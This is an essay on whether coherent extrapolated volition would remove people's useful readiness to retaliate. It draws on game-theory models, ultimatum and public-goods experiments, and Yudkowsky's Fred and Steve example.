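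Heller and Mohlin prove that in almost all games only efficient outcomes can be stable, however easy deception is. The most cunning people can still see each other's preferences, so if they treated each other badly, equally cunning newcomers who cooperated among themselves would do better and spread.

However, in games where players can punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from departing from it is smaller than what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. This is the lowest ratio, across levels of cunning, of the cost of extra cunning to the chance that it fools someone with the least cunning.

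Suppose two traders each earn 10 by dealing honestly, and either could earn 11 by cheating an honest partner. Extra cunning lets a trader fool a naive partner half the time. If it costs 0.3, each successful deception costs 0.6 on average, which is less than the gain of 1, so becoming a cheat is profitable and honest trade breaks down. If it costs 0.8, each success costs 1.6 and honest trade survives.

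This makes Frank's point about copying more exact. Pretending has to burden the pretender enough relative to how often it works and how much it brings in, so a pretence that rarely works can be quite easy without doing much harm. But Heller and Mohlin also assume that people who are good at deceiving are equally good at detecting deception, so their model doesn't cover a gifted actor who is easy to fool.

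### The evidence from rejected offers

*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) uses an ultimatum game in which a proposer offers a responder a share of 4 euros, in whole euros, and neither gets anything if he rejects it. She can keep all 4 if she knows that he will accept any offer, but her best offer is 2 if she knows that he will reject anything less, so his stubbornness earns him 2 euros.

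Akdeniz and van Veelen stress that this kind of commitment doesn't necessarily make a group better off. A lender whom borrowers fear makes lending possible, which benefits both sides, but a stubborn responder only gets a larger share of the same 4 euros. They acknowledge that the theory's weakest point is that someone who only seems committed would have an advantage once committed people are common. They set aside the question of how commitment is possible, and argue that people's behaviour suggests it evolved.

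Other economists have tried to explain rejections without assuming that commitment brings a benefit. One idea is that rejecting a tiny offer is a mistake that costs little. A responder who turns down 1 euro out of 10 loses only 1 euro, while a proposer who offers 1 when the responder would have accepted 2 loses 8. Evolution would therefore remove stubborn responders more slowly than greedy proposers, and while stubborn responders remained, proposers would do better to make larger offers.

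*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) tests explanations of this sort against pooled data from many experiments. More people set a minimum acceptable offer between a quarter and a half of the money than set one below a quarter. If rejecting only ever cost people money, zero would be the most common minimum, and higher minimums would be steadily rarer. Responders also accept an offer of zero less than half the time, whereas selfish people who were merely careless would accept it about half the time.

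The data therefore count against any theory in which rejecting offers brings no benefit, but they don't establish that the benefit is commitment. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's commitment model, stubborn responders get better offers only because proposers can find out how little each responder will accept.

Letting people choose whom they deal with helps some committed people and hurts others. As Akdeniz and van Veelen point out, someone with money to entrust will pick a partner who is committed to paying it back, but a proposer will pick a responder who rejects fewer offers. Jones could lose out as the stubborn responder does. Suppose that for every thief who recognises his temper, he loses *B* dollars of business from honest people who recognise it and stay away. The threshold becomes *c*/(*L* + *c* − *B*). If *B* is 100 dollars, it rises from one third to one half, and if *B* is 200, he can't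 come out ahead.

Wang and Wu's model lets people choose their partners. They find that even when people can't see each other's preferences, one kind of preference does at least as well as any rival. People with this preference care only about their dealings with others who share it, and in those dealings they try to maximize the joint payoff. They protect themselves from exploiters by leaving, so they don't need revenge. But people lose nothing by leaving in this model, whereas a herder can't easily find better neighbours.

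### Mistakes, feuds and misdirected punishment

A man with a temper will sometimes take offence when none was meant. Each such mistake costs Jones 300 dollars in lost earnings, since he has no briefcase to recover. If he makes one mistake for every three would-be thieves he meets, the threshold doubles to two thirds. If he makes two, his mistakes cost him 200 dollars per thief, which is the most his temper could save him, so he can't come out ahead even if every thief recognises his temper.

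Retaliation can also provoke further attacks, as it almost always did for decades between the Hatfields and the McCoys. Suppose that each time Jones punishes someone, there is a chance *r* that the offender or his family attacks again, and that Jones punishes this attack as well. One theft then costs him (*L* + *c*)/(1 − *r*) on average. If *r* is one quarter, the cost is 400 dollars, and more than half of thieves would have to recognise him for the disposition to pay. If *r* is nine tenths, the cost is 3,000 dollars, and more than 93 per cent would have to recognise him.

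Punishment may also fall on the wrong people. Researchers study this with the public goods game, in which group members can contribute to a common project. *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2009) describes the version that economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used in two experiments. Each member of a four-person group received 20 units. Every unit contributed became 1.6 units, which the four shared equally, so the contributor got back only 0.4. Each person did best by contributing nothing, but if all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 units. In some rounds, players could then spend units to punish each other, and in the later experiment each unit spent took 3 from the person punished.

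In experiments, people often punished group members who had contributed less than they had, even when the groups changed every round and the punisher couldn't benefit later. Hetzer and Sornette simulated a population in which such punishment could evolve. When the simulated people disliked seeing someone contribute no more than they did and earn at least as much, they evolved to spend about 0.2 units on punishment for each unit that person contributed less than they did, which matches the experiments. But some of the real players also punished people who contributed *more* than they did, which the model leaves out.

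This omission matters, because punishment of generous people is common in some places. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished. When students could punish each other, they contributed on average about 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and about 6 in Athens. In some cities, students punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some, punishment of high contributors was enough to cancel the increase in cooperation that punishment otherwise brings. One likely motive is revenge by low contributors against people they suspected of punishing them earlier.

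Herrmann and his co-authors found more punishment of generous people in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of things like tax evasion. This complicates the defence of vengefulness, because a herder has the most reason to remain disposed to retaliate where there are no police, and that may also be where people most often direct their anger at those who behave well. The comparison is only suggestive, since students playing for small sums are in a very different situation from herders.

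In earlier models, punishment helped cooperation to evolve, but those models allowed only the punishment of people who didn't cooperate. When Rand and Nowak (2011) allowed every kind of punishment in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*, punishment no longer increased cooperation, and a good deal of punishment of cooperators evolved.

### Neighbours and strangers

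Even punishing the right people can leave the punisher worse off. For *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people in Boston play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. After each round, the pair had a three in four chance of playing another. Some players could only cooperate or defect, while others could also pay 1 unit to take 4 from their partner. This option raised cooperation from 21 to 52 per cent of choices in one version of the game, and from 43 to 60 per cent in another where cooperating helped the partner more. But it didn't raise average earnings, and the people who earned most tended not to use it. They usually responded to defection by defecting, which is also retaliation but costs much less.

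These players didn't know a new partner's record, so a punisher had to build a reputation from nothing in each pairing, and most pairings ended within a few rounds. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared groups that played a public goods game for 10 rounds with groups that played for 50. Over 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't, because members cooperated once they had learned to expect punishment, and hardly anyone had to pay to punish any more. However, the gain went to the whole group, so a member who left the punishing to others would have shared in it.

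Time and recognition are of little use to someone who has no means of retaliating. Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009), in *Hold-up*, consider an investor who puts money into a joint project with no enforceable contract. Once she has paid, her partner can demand a larger share. They predicted from theory, and confirmed in an experiment, that her readiness to take revenge can protect her, but only if she controls the proceeds of the investment, because otherwise her partner has no reason to fear her anger.

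Whether the herder's temper benefits him therefore depends on where he lives. Suppose that a theft costs him 200 dollars and retaliating costs another 100. In his village, nine in ten would-be thieves know he retaliates and leave his sheep alone, so he loses an average of 30 dollars per would-be thief, while a calm man would lose 200. In a city where only one in five can tell, he would lose 240. If the city's police also recover half of what thieves take from any victim, a calm man there would lose only 100 dollars and the herder 160, so his temper would cost him 60 dollars per would-be thief. For his temper to pay, more than half of would-be thieves would then have to recognize it, instead of more than a third.

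## What reflection does to anger in bargaining experiments

The calculations about the herder all treated his temper as fixed. But value extrapolation is based on what he would want after more thought, and he may decide that one stolen sheep isn't worth a fight. If reflection always had that effect, extrapolation would remove the temper that protects him, without anyone intending it. Nobody has tested this on herders, but psychologists and economists have tested something like it on responders in the ultimatum game. Some compare reflective people with impulsive ones. Others make people wait, give them a tranquilliser, or teach them to see an insulting offer differently.

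### Reflective people and low offers

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions where a person has to resist the first answer that comes to mind. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, used the test to find out whether people who resist such answers also resist the urge to turn down a bad offer.

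First, 184 students each considered an offer of $2 out of $10, and 54 per cent accepted. Those who accepted then answered an average of 1.16 of seven test questions correctly, compared with 0.76 for those who refused. How logical or intuitive the students considered themselves made no significant difference.

In Study 2, another 306 students accepted or rejected 20 offers from a $10 pot (four each of $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1) and then took a 17-question test. Students with higher scores accepted more offers, though the correlation was weak (*r* = .14).

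A proposer's average earnings from an offer depend on how often people accept it. If 79 per cent accept $4, a proposer who offers it keeps $6 in 79 cases out of 100 and gets nothing in the rest, an average of $4.74. The most reflective students in the table are the 96 who answered at least five questions correctly. Their acceptance rates are approximate because Calvillo and Burgeno give them only in a chart.

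| Offer | Accepted by all students | Proposer's average take | Accepted by the most reflective | Proposer's average take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

A proposer earns the most on average by offering half, or $5, to the whole sample, but $4 to the most reflective students. An accepted offer of $4 leaves him $6 instead of $5, so he earns more by offering $4 if people accept it more than five sixths as often as they accept $5. In the whole sample, 79 per cent accepted $4, just below the 80 per cent threshold.

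If proposers could tell who was reflective, the reflective students would therefore earn less than the others. A student who gets an offer of $4 and accepts it 92 per cent of the time earns $3.68 on average, whereas an ordinary student who gets an offer of $5 earns $4.80. If proposers couldn't tell and made everyone the same offers, reflective students would earn more, because they would turn down fewer offers. Jones's temper likewise helped or hurt him depending on whether thieves noticed it.

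These figures are weak evidence. The 6-cent difference between $4.80 and $4.74 is well within sampling error, since the true acceptance rate for $4 could easily be 2 percentage points higher or lower, which would change the proposer's average by 12 cents. Test scores explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's decisions. If reflection worked by restraining anger at unfairness, we would expect a larger effect for low offers than for fair ones, but the effect was not significantly larger. Calvillo and Burgeno suggest that high scorers may simply have understood the game better. The students also knew that the experimenters would pay only a random few of them, and people reject hypothetical offers more often than real ones.

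The "most reflective" participants were reflective only compared with the others, since they may have missed 12 of 17 questions. Even they rejected about three in four offers of $1.

### Ten minutes, or a day

Comparing different people can't establish what reflection does to any one of them. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, varied the timing of the decision instead. They had 168 students in Maastricht play the ultimatum game for 10 euros. After seeing the offer, half of the responders decided immediately, while the other half first spent about ten minutes filling in a questionnaire.

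Among people who decided immediately, none accepted 1 euro and 16 per cent accepted 2 euros. After the delay, 66 per cent accepted 1 euro and 75 per cent accepted 2. The results were the same whether the questionnaire asked about favourite colours, social justice or problems from intelligence tests, so the wait itself probably caused the effect.

Grimm and Mengel calculate that a proposer would have earned most by offering 5 euros to responders who decided at once and 1 euro to responders who waited ten minutes. The wait removed the protection that responders had gained from their readiness to reject low offers. Proposers, who knew about the delay in advance, seem to have partly expected this. They offered somewhat less when the responder had to wait, although the increase in offers of 0 or 1 euro fell just short of statistical significance. Responders who waited still earned slightly more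 on average, though not significantly so, presumably because most proposers hadn't lowered their offers as far as they profitably could have. Each condition had only 42 responders, and only some of them received low offers, so the percentages are based on small numbers.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a much larger experiment online, with 1,250 participants, and found a weaker effect. Proposers could offer either an even split of 10 units or an 8:2 split in their own favour. Responders answered, and only then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. Some participants played for cash, at one euro per unit. Others played for lottery tickets, each worth a euro on average, with a chance at one of six 500-euro prizes.

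Among those playing for cash, 42.6 per cent rejected the 8:2 offer at first and 39.4 per cent rejected it a day later. Among those playing for tickets, rejections fell from 27.7 to 20.5 per cent. Eleven ticket players switched from rejecting to accepting, and three switched the other way. Nine of the eleven explained that two tickets were better than none. Both groups reported about the same amount of anger, so the big prizes seem to have given the ticket players a stronger reason to set their anger aside. This fits Frank's comparison of anger to a tax, in which Jones is angry enough to go to court for one day but not for four.

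A day's reflection also did not change the proposer's best offer. When responders played for cash, an 8:2 offer would have earned him 4.60 euros on average based on their first answers and 4.85 based on their final ones, both slightly less than an even split. When they played for tickets, an 8:2 offer would have earned him more than an even split based on either set of answers.

The two experiments' results may differ because Oechssler and colleagues' responders had already given an answer, which people may be reluctant to reverse, while Grimm and Mengel's responders had not. A pause before deciding may thus reduce anger more than a chance to reconsider. If so, old grudges might be harder for value extrapolation to remove than new ones, because people would already have taken a position on them.

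### Drugs, reappraisal and meditation

A delay gives people time both to think and to calm down. In *Limbic Justice*, Gospic, Mohlin and colleagues (2011) tried to calm people without giving them extra time. They gave the tranquilliser oxazepam to 18 people and a placebo to 17. An hour later, each person lay in a brain scanner and watched film clips in which proposers announced how much they would keep. The placebo group rejected 37.6 per cent of unfair offers, and the oxazepam group rejected 19.0 per cent. The two groups rated the offers as equally unfair. The difference in rejections was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant after the researchers adjusted for sex.

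A tranquilliser doesn't make people better informed or better at reasoning, so its effect hardly counts as reflection. But the result suggests that a person can keep all his beliefs about what others owe him and still become easier to exploit. A procedure that checked only whether people's moral judgements had stayed the same would not detect the change.

Reappraisal comes closer to reflection. It means reinterpreting an event so that it hurts less, for instance by telling oneself that it's only a game or that the other player may have made a mistake. Calvillo and Burgeno cite a 2010 experiment by van 't Wout, Chang and Sanfey, in which responders told to reappraise their emotions accepted unfair offers more often than other responders did. *Emotion Regulation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions two other experiments in which reappraisal made people less willing to pay to punish someone in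 the ultimatum game.

Reappraisal improves a person's thinking only if the new interpretation is true. A proposer who offers 1 dollar out of 10 has usually not made a mistake, so a responder who calms down by assuming the offer was a mistake is usually wrong. Better information would sometimes confirm a person's anger.

Reappraisal can affect proposers as well. In *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, people who reappraised a provocation later offered $3.90 on average, while those who distracted themselves from it offered $3.41. An extrapolation of everyone's values would change both sides of every bargain, so responders might put up with more while proposers tried to take less. Participants in the experiment still offered less to the person who had provoked them ($2.85 on average) than to someone who hadn't ($4.06).

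*Does interoceptive awareness affect the ability to regulate unfair treatment by others?* cites a study by Kirk, Downar and Montague (2011) that compared 26 experienced Buddhist meditators with 40 people who had never meditated. The meditators more often accepted the most unfair offers, those of 5 or 10 per cent of the sum. According to *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, meditators may observe their bodily reactions without judging them and therefore act on them less impulsively.

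People who take up meditation may have been calmer to begin with. However, *Mindfulness training increases cooperative decision making in economic exchanges* (Kirk, Gu and colleagues, 2016) reports an effect of training, which suggests that the practice itself contributes. Of the people in these experiments, long-term meditators probably come closest to having changed their own character in a direction they chose, which makes them the best available evidence on one of CEV's conditions, that people be more like the people they wish to be.

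### When self-control leads people to reject

The evidence so far suggests that rejecting an offer is the impulse and accepting it is the considered choice, but a brain stimulation experiment points the other way. In *Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex*, Knoch, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with self-control and keeping to a goal. Their 52 responders then played for 20 Swiss francs, with offers between 4 and 10.

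Responders given a sham treatment accepted 9.3 per cent of offers of 4 francs, compared with 14.7 per cent for those with the left side suppressed and 44.7 per cent for those with the right side suppressed. The right-side group accepted these offers almost as quickly as fair ones, while the others hesitated. Yet it judged 4 francs just as unfair as the other groups did. When a computer had picked the offer at random, so there was nobody to blame, the pulses made no significant difference.

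Weakening people's self-control did not make them reject more offers, which suggests that rejection is not simply an outburst. Knoch and colleagues conclude that people have to control the temptation to take the money. On this reading, a responder who refuses 4 francs is exercising self-control.

Calvillo and Burgeno list studies in which people rejected more offers if they took longer to decide, liked thinking hard, or were better at stopping themselves from making a movement. They also list studies with the opposite result, in which people rejected more offers when they were short of time, short of sleep or drunk. Bad moods don't explain every refusal. Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010), in *I'm Worth More than That*, found that people who tend to have more positive feelings and fewer negative ones rejected more unfair offers, perhaps because they thought they deserved better.

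These findings are compatible if, as Gospic and colleagues propose, a refusal can come either from a fast emotional reaction or from a slower process that takes account of norms, reputation and future dealings. A tranquilliser might weaken the fast reaction while magnetic pulses weaken the slower process, and either would make people accept more offers. If that is right, a herder who lost his quick temper might still punish thieves because he had concluded that he should. Strengthening his self-control might even make him punish them more reliably.

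### Refusing money when it punishes nobody

In the ordinary ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer also hurts the proposer. Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, removed that effect with an impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing but the proposer keeps her share. Rejecting therefore doesn't punish the proposer, and it makes the outcome more unequal. Responders still rejected 30 to 40 per cent of unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ultimatum game. The rejection rate was about the same in a private version, where the proposer never learned of the rejection.

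Yamagishi and colleagues interpret this as emotional commitment. Anger and moral disgust lead people to disregard the immediate consequences of their actions, and by behaving consistently they earn a reputation for not tolerating unfair treatment. This is close to Frank's account. A responder gains nothing by refusing 2 dollars in secret, but someone who refuses even then is unlikely to back down when a proposer is watching.

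Such a refusal also looks easy for extrapolation to discard. The responder has lost money without hurting or impressing anyone. On reflection, he could say little in its defense except that taking the money would have felt demeaning.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, objected that Yamagishi's responders might have worried about what the experimenters would think. They had students in Hefei take an envelope of real money into a cubicle, where they could pocket the money or leave it, and then drop the sealed envelope into a ballot box. Among students offered 2 yuan out of 10, the share who left the money was 31.3 per cent when neither the experimenter nor the supposed proposer could find out what they had done, and between 53 and 59 per cent when one or both could. Worry about other people's opinions therefore explains many of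 the refusals, but not all of them.

Anger may not explain the rest. In a questionnaire about imaginary offers, 26 per cent of the students in the fully private condition said they would refuse 9 yuan out of 10, an offer that gives no reason to be angry with the proposer. Some of the students who left 2 yuan in the envelope may have objected to inequality in general, or not cared about such small sums.

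*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) contradicts the emotional account more directly. Proposers chose between an even split and an 80:20 split without knowing whether they were playing the ultimatum game or the impunity game. Earlier experiments had often used prearranged offers, which participants might not have believed were real. Responders rejected 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5 per cent in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger in the impunity game, where rejecting an offer couldn't hurt the proposer. Sensors on some responders' faces detected frowns at unfair offers, but frowning didn't predict rejection.

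Buskens and colleagues conclude that people reject offers to punish unfairness or restore equality, not because anger overrides their judgement. But the anger in their experiment was mild. Even in the impunity game it averaged 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately". We can therefore infer little from the result about men like the Hatfields. Buskens and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis that links rejection to aggression as well as to people's preferences about fairness, so both explanations probably hold for some people.

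The dispute affects whether extrapolation would remove a responder's willingness to reject low offers. If anger makes him ignore consequences he would otherwise care about, he might accept the offer once calm. But if he knows he is giving up 2 dollars and thinks that a fair price for stopping a greedy proposer from keeping 8, he has no reason to change his mind when he calms down.

Removing people's readiness to reject unfair offers might not make them less kind. In experiments with several games, *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* found no fixed link between punishing unfairness and rewarding kindness. Economists had often treated the two as expressions of a single preference for fairness.

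### From a calm responder to an idealised one

Everyone in these experiments started thinking after the offer had arrived, when causal decision theory recommends accepting it, so it is not very surprising that many people decide to accept within ten minutes.

A responder who started thinking earlier could ask which offers she would like proposers to expect her to refuse. Grimm and Mengel's results suggest that this expectation could earn her a good deal more, since a proposer did best by offering 5 euros to people who would refuse low offers and 1 euro to people who probably wouldn't. She might therefore decide, even without anger, to refuse low offers. Supporters of logical decision theory, the family to which UDT belongs, have proposed a rule of this kind, under which a responder rejects low offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. No responder in these experiments chose such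 a rule and had it disclosed to proposers, so the results leave open whether much longer reflection would lead people to accept low offers or to refuse them more calmly.

The experiments also measure only single episodes. A responder who has cooled down and taken 1 euro may be just as furious at the next stingy offer, in which case the delay changed his action but not his disposition. And a delay mostly affects anger, which tends to fade by itself. The man who is still planning revenge a year after someone mocked his father at a wedding has already had far more time to cool down than any of these responders, so reflection will change his mind only if it gives him a reason to.

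The effect of a few minutes of calm shows a danger in reflection that stops too early. People can quickly see that rejecting an offer costs them money. It takes more thought to see that they had been getting better offers because they were ready to reject low ones. If extrapolation stopped between these two realizations, people would be willing to accept 1 euro, and proposers would have good reason to offer only that.

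## What value extrapolation does to anger and hatred

CEV would continue for much longer than ten minutes or a day, and it would change more than a person's mood. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that uses a detailed model of someone's mind to predict what the person would think if he learned new facts, thought for a year, or grew up for another fifty years. These changes happen only in the model, so the real herder would still have his temper. But he would lose its protection if the AI then acted on his calmer counterpart's wishes, for instance by making him as mild as that counterpart wanted, or by settling his disputes on terms a calm man would accept.

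### The herder under each condition

CEV begins with what people would want if they knew more. The herder might learn that the boy who took his sheep was starving, and no longer want to punish him. He might also learn that three other men looked over his flock that winter and left it alone because of his reputation. The AI would take both facts into account, so how knowing more affects his desire to punish depends on the facts in his valley.

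The herder would also learn about himself. If McCullough and colleagues are right, he wants revenge because the desire deterred attacks on his ancestors. Philosophers call it a debunking argument when someone uses a belief's evolutionary origin to discredit it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, examines how such arguments affect attempts to align AI with human values. If the herder thinks that thieves deserve to suffer, he might become less sure once he realises that evolution would have given him this belief whether or not it was true. But if he values his temper because it keeps thieves away, its history gives him some evidence that it works.

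Yudkowsky illustrates thinking faster with someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The herder might realise that he could protect his sheep more easily by keeping dogs or by agreeing with his cousins to hunt for stolen animals together. He would then have less reason to stay hot-tempered. But he might consider every alternative, conclude that none would stop a determined thief, and become more attached to his temper than before.

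People would also be more like the people they wish they were. This condition is probably the most likely to remove anger, because many people dislike their own tempers. In his later account, Yudkowsky describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes his motive is kindness. If this person could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. The herder, who has always believed that he fights for his family, might be similarly shocked to find that he enjoys it.

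However, this condition relies on each person's own ideals, and in an honour culture a man may wish he were fiercer than he is. Suppose the herder once let an insult pass, has been ashamed of it for twenty years, and wishes he were more vengeful. Making him more like the person he wishes he were would make his temper worse.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to also model how people would influence each other as they matured together, rather than extrapolate who each person would become if they made all their decisions in isolation. If the herder's neighbours matured too, fewer of them would steal and he would have less need of his temper. But if a few went on stealing, a herder who had become gentle would lose sheep in the model, and would learn that his temper had helped deter thieves.

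He would learn this only if the AI modelled the thefts. Yudkowsky suggests that CEV may exclude some social influences as not worth extrapolating, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. An AI that excluded theft and feuding on the same grounds would leave out the experiences that teach people why they need to be ready to retaliate.

Finally, CEV would extrapolate people as they wish it to, so a person's volition should include only the desires he wants it to include. The AI would therefore determine whether the herder wants his vengefulness to count before determining what he would like done. He will say no if he is ashamed of his rages, but yes if he believes he owes it to his dead father to avenge him, even if he takes no pleasure in it. His answer may also depend on whether the AI consults him as he is today or after it has changed him in all the other ways.

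### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky discusses hatred in a second story about Fred, the man who wanted the diamond. Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who doesn't hate anyone, and his wish to be free of hatred would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that celestial beings were a myth. The AI works out that if Fred hated Steve less, he would reject the killing and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

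Few people would disagree, but Fred's horror is weaker evidence than it seems. People who stop hating someone usually stop wanting to kill him, and losing other feelings changes what people want in much the same way. If an AI reduced a father's love for his daughter, he might be appalled at how much of his life he had devoted to her. We wouldn't conclude that he never really wanted to look after her.

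Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would think of Fred's regret about Steve as we think of his regret about choosing the wrong box. But when Fred learns where the diamond is, he only adds to what he already knew, so he has no reason to go back to box A. With Steve, each version of Fred would regret becoming the other, because the calm Fred is horrified by the man who hated Steve, and the Fred who hates Steve would be disgusted by a man who let Steve walk away.

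The better reason for leaving out the killing is that Fred wants to be rid of his hatred. This makes Yudkowsky's case much stronger than one in which the AI just calms Fred down. But this wish is only one of Fred's desires, and it isn't obvious why it should take priority just because it is about his other desires. It has a better claim to priority if Fred would still stand by it when he knew all the relevant facts.

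Yudkowsky says that the wish survives when Fred stops believing in celestial beings, but not whether it would survive if Fred learned how his hatred affects the way other people treat him. Nobody can rob or stab a being of pure energy, so Fred may have chosen this ideal without thinking about deterrence.

Suppose Steve really is dangerous, and has stayed away from Fred's children for years because he can see that Fred would kill him if he hurt them. Fred might learn this and still want to stop hating Steve, or he might decide to keep hating him until Steve moves away. Neither decision gives Fred a reason to kill Steve now, because the threat is working. So Yudkowsky can be right about the killing even if Fred's volition includes his hatred, or at least a readiness to fight back.

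### Asking in a different order

Fred's answer could depend on when he learns about deterrence and whether the AI reduces his hatred before or after asking him about it. The answers below are guesses at what Fred might say if his hatred were protecting his children.

| What the AI does in its model of Fred | What Fred might say about his hatred |
|---|---|
| Reduces it, then asks him | Leave it out, because it was vile. |
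| Reduces it, tells him what it deterred, then asks him | He doesn't want to hate again, but he wants something else to protect his children. |
| Tells him what it deters, then asks him, and reduces it only if he agrees | Keep it for as long as Steve lives nearby. |
| Asks him at once | Leave it out, because hatred is never a good reason to kill. |

The second answer may be the best of the four if something else can protect the children. If nothing can, Fred is in trouble, because a calm man can't easily make himself hate someone when hatred would be useful.

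Yudkowsky recognises that the order of questions matters. We can ask what someone would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, and then what he would count as wisdom if he were wiser in that sense. But we can't start by asking how he would define "flongy" (a word Yudkowsky made up) if he were flongier, because we would need the definition to ask the question. This order suggests that knowledge should come before changes of character. Fred would then hear about deterrence while he still hated Steve, but in Yudkowsky's story he never hears about it.

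Yudkowsky also wouldn't object to an AI that tried a second order of evaluation if people's wishes failed to cohere under the first. The AI might then choose an order that removed hatred early, even if it represented Fred less accurately, because that order would be more likely to produce agreement. Yudkowsky argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, since the Israelis hate the Palestinians and the Palestinians hate the Israelis, whereas wishes like those of Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. But a readiness to punish anyone who steals sheep needn't cancel out, because every herder in the valley can share it.

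In a discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), one commenter doubted that the order matters. The commenter argued that learning itself changes you, so you can't take control of your own mind first and learn things only later. On this view, Hitler would have become a different man if he had fully taken in what his hatred of Jews had brought him, whatever order he learned things in.

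Another commenter replied that people interpret new facts in the light of what they already know, and that Hitler might have kept his hatred because he enjoyed feeling superior. This commenter compared some preferences to a taste for beer, which most people dislike at first but many learn to enjoy. Whether a person ends up liking beer can depend on his history, and those who never learn to like it don't miss it.

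Both points could apply to the herder. If he only wants to keep his sheep, the order in which he learns things shouldn't change his conclusion, because the number of thieves in the valley is the same whenever he learns it. But if he also has to decide whether he minds being a hateful man, he might answer differently after a year without hatred.

The same discussion includes a possible safeguard: try a change for a while, undo it, and let the original person decide from the record whether to make it again. The record would show the herder how calm he had been. It would also show how many sheep he had lost because of the change, provided the trial lasted long enough for his neighbours to notice it.

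### Distance and muddle

Yudkowsky proposes some rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. One is distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the result. At a medium distance, he would need a lot of education and argument first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

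Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the killing at medium distance. The idea that the herder's temper protects his sheep is at a very short distance, since he would probably say he already knew it. If the AI gave more weight to nearer conclusions, the herder's wish to be feared would count for more than a wish to be gentle that he would form only after years of argument.

Another measure is muddle, or self-contradiction. You are muddled about bananas if you wouldn't want one after getting it but would complain about not getting one. The herder is muddled if he is ashamed of his temper in quiet years but curses himself for being soft whenever somebody robs him. Muddle reduces the weight of a wish, although strong feeling increases that weight.

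Distance and muddle weaken a wish for something to happen more than a wish to prevent it. Yudkowsky wants CEV to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" A wish that Fred not kill Steve would therefore count for a lot, even at medium distance. Making everyone in the valley less vengeful is a specific change, so it would need much wider and clearer support. If a distant future version of the herder foresaw that thefts would follow, his objection could help stop the change.

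These rules might protect a disposition to retaliate better than the story of Fred and Steve suggests. But Yudkowsky calls the rules ad hoc, and before he finished the paper he came to doubt that the ones about influence belonged in the initial procedure.

Yudkowsky is stricter about what people may do to each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should go no further, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too keen to interfere with others "for their own good". He thinks different precautions apply to a powerful AI, so the herder couldn't count on making the final decision.

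### If no procedure is the right one

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether reflection would lead people to the same values. He begins with one of Yudkowsky's arguments about AI. You can correct a false belief about the world when your predictions go wrong, but if you settle on one consistent set of values rather than another, nothing in the world shows that you have made a mistake. An AI that sorted out its internal conflicts could therefore end up with any of a huge number of sets of values.

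Carlsmith asks why the same isn't true of humans, whose minds also have conflicting parts. People's values might converge if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He still thinks that a great many people would make a much better future than an AI that only wanted to make paperclips.

The same problem can arise within one person. Suppose one extrapolation procedure leads to a Fred who forgives Steve, another leads to a Fred who never will, and both Freds are consistent and well informed. If what is good for Fred is just what an idealised Fred would want, there is no further fact that determines which of them we should follow. Asking Fred which procedure he prefers may not settle the matter, because each idealised Fred would probably prefer the procedure that produced him.

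However, some mistakes about anger are factual. A herder who is wrong about whether thieves avoid vengeful men will lose sheep. We can therefore say that an extrapolation that ignores deterrence has gone wrong, without knowing which idealised herder is the right one. Carlsmith's problem arises only after the herder knows how much safety his hatred brings him and has to decide whether that safety is worth being a hateful man.

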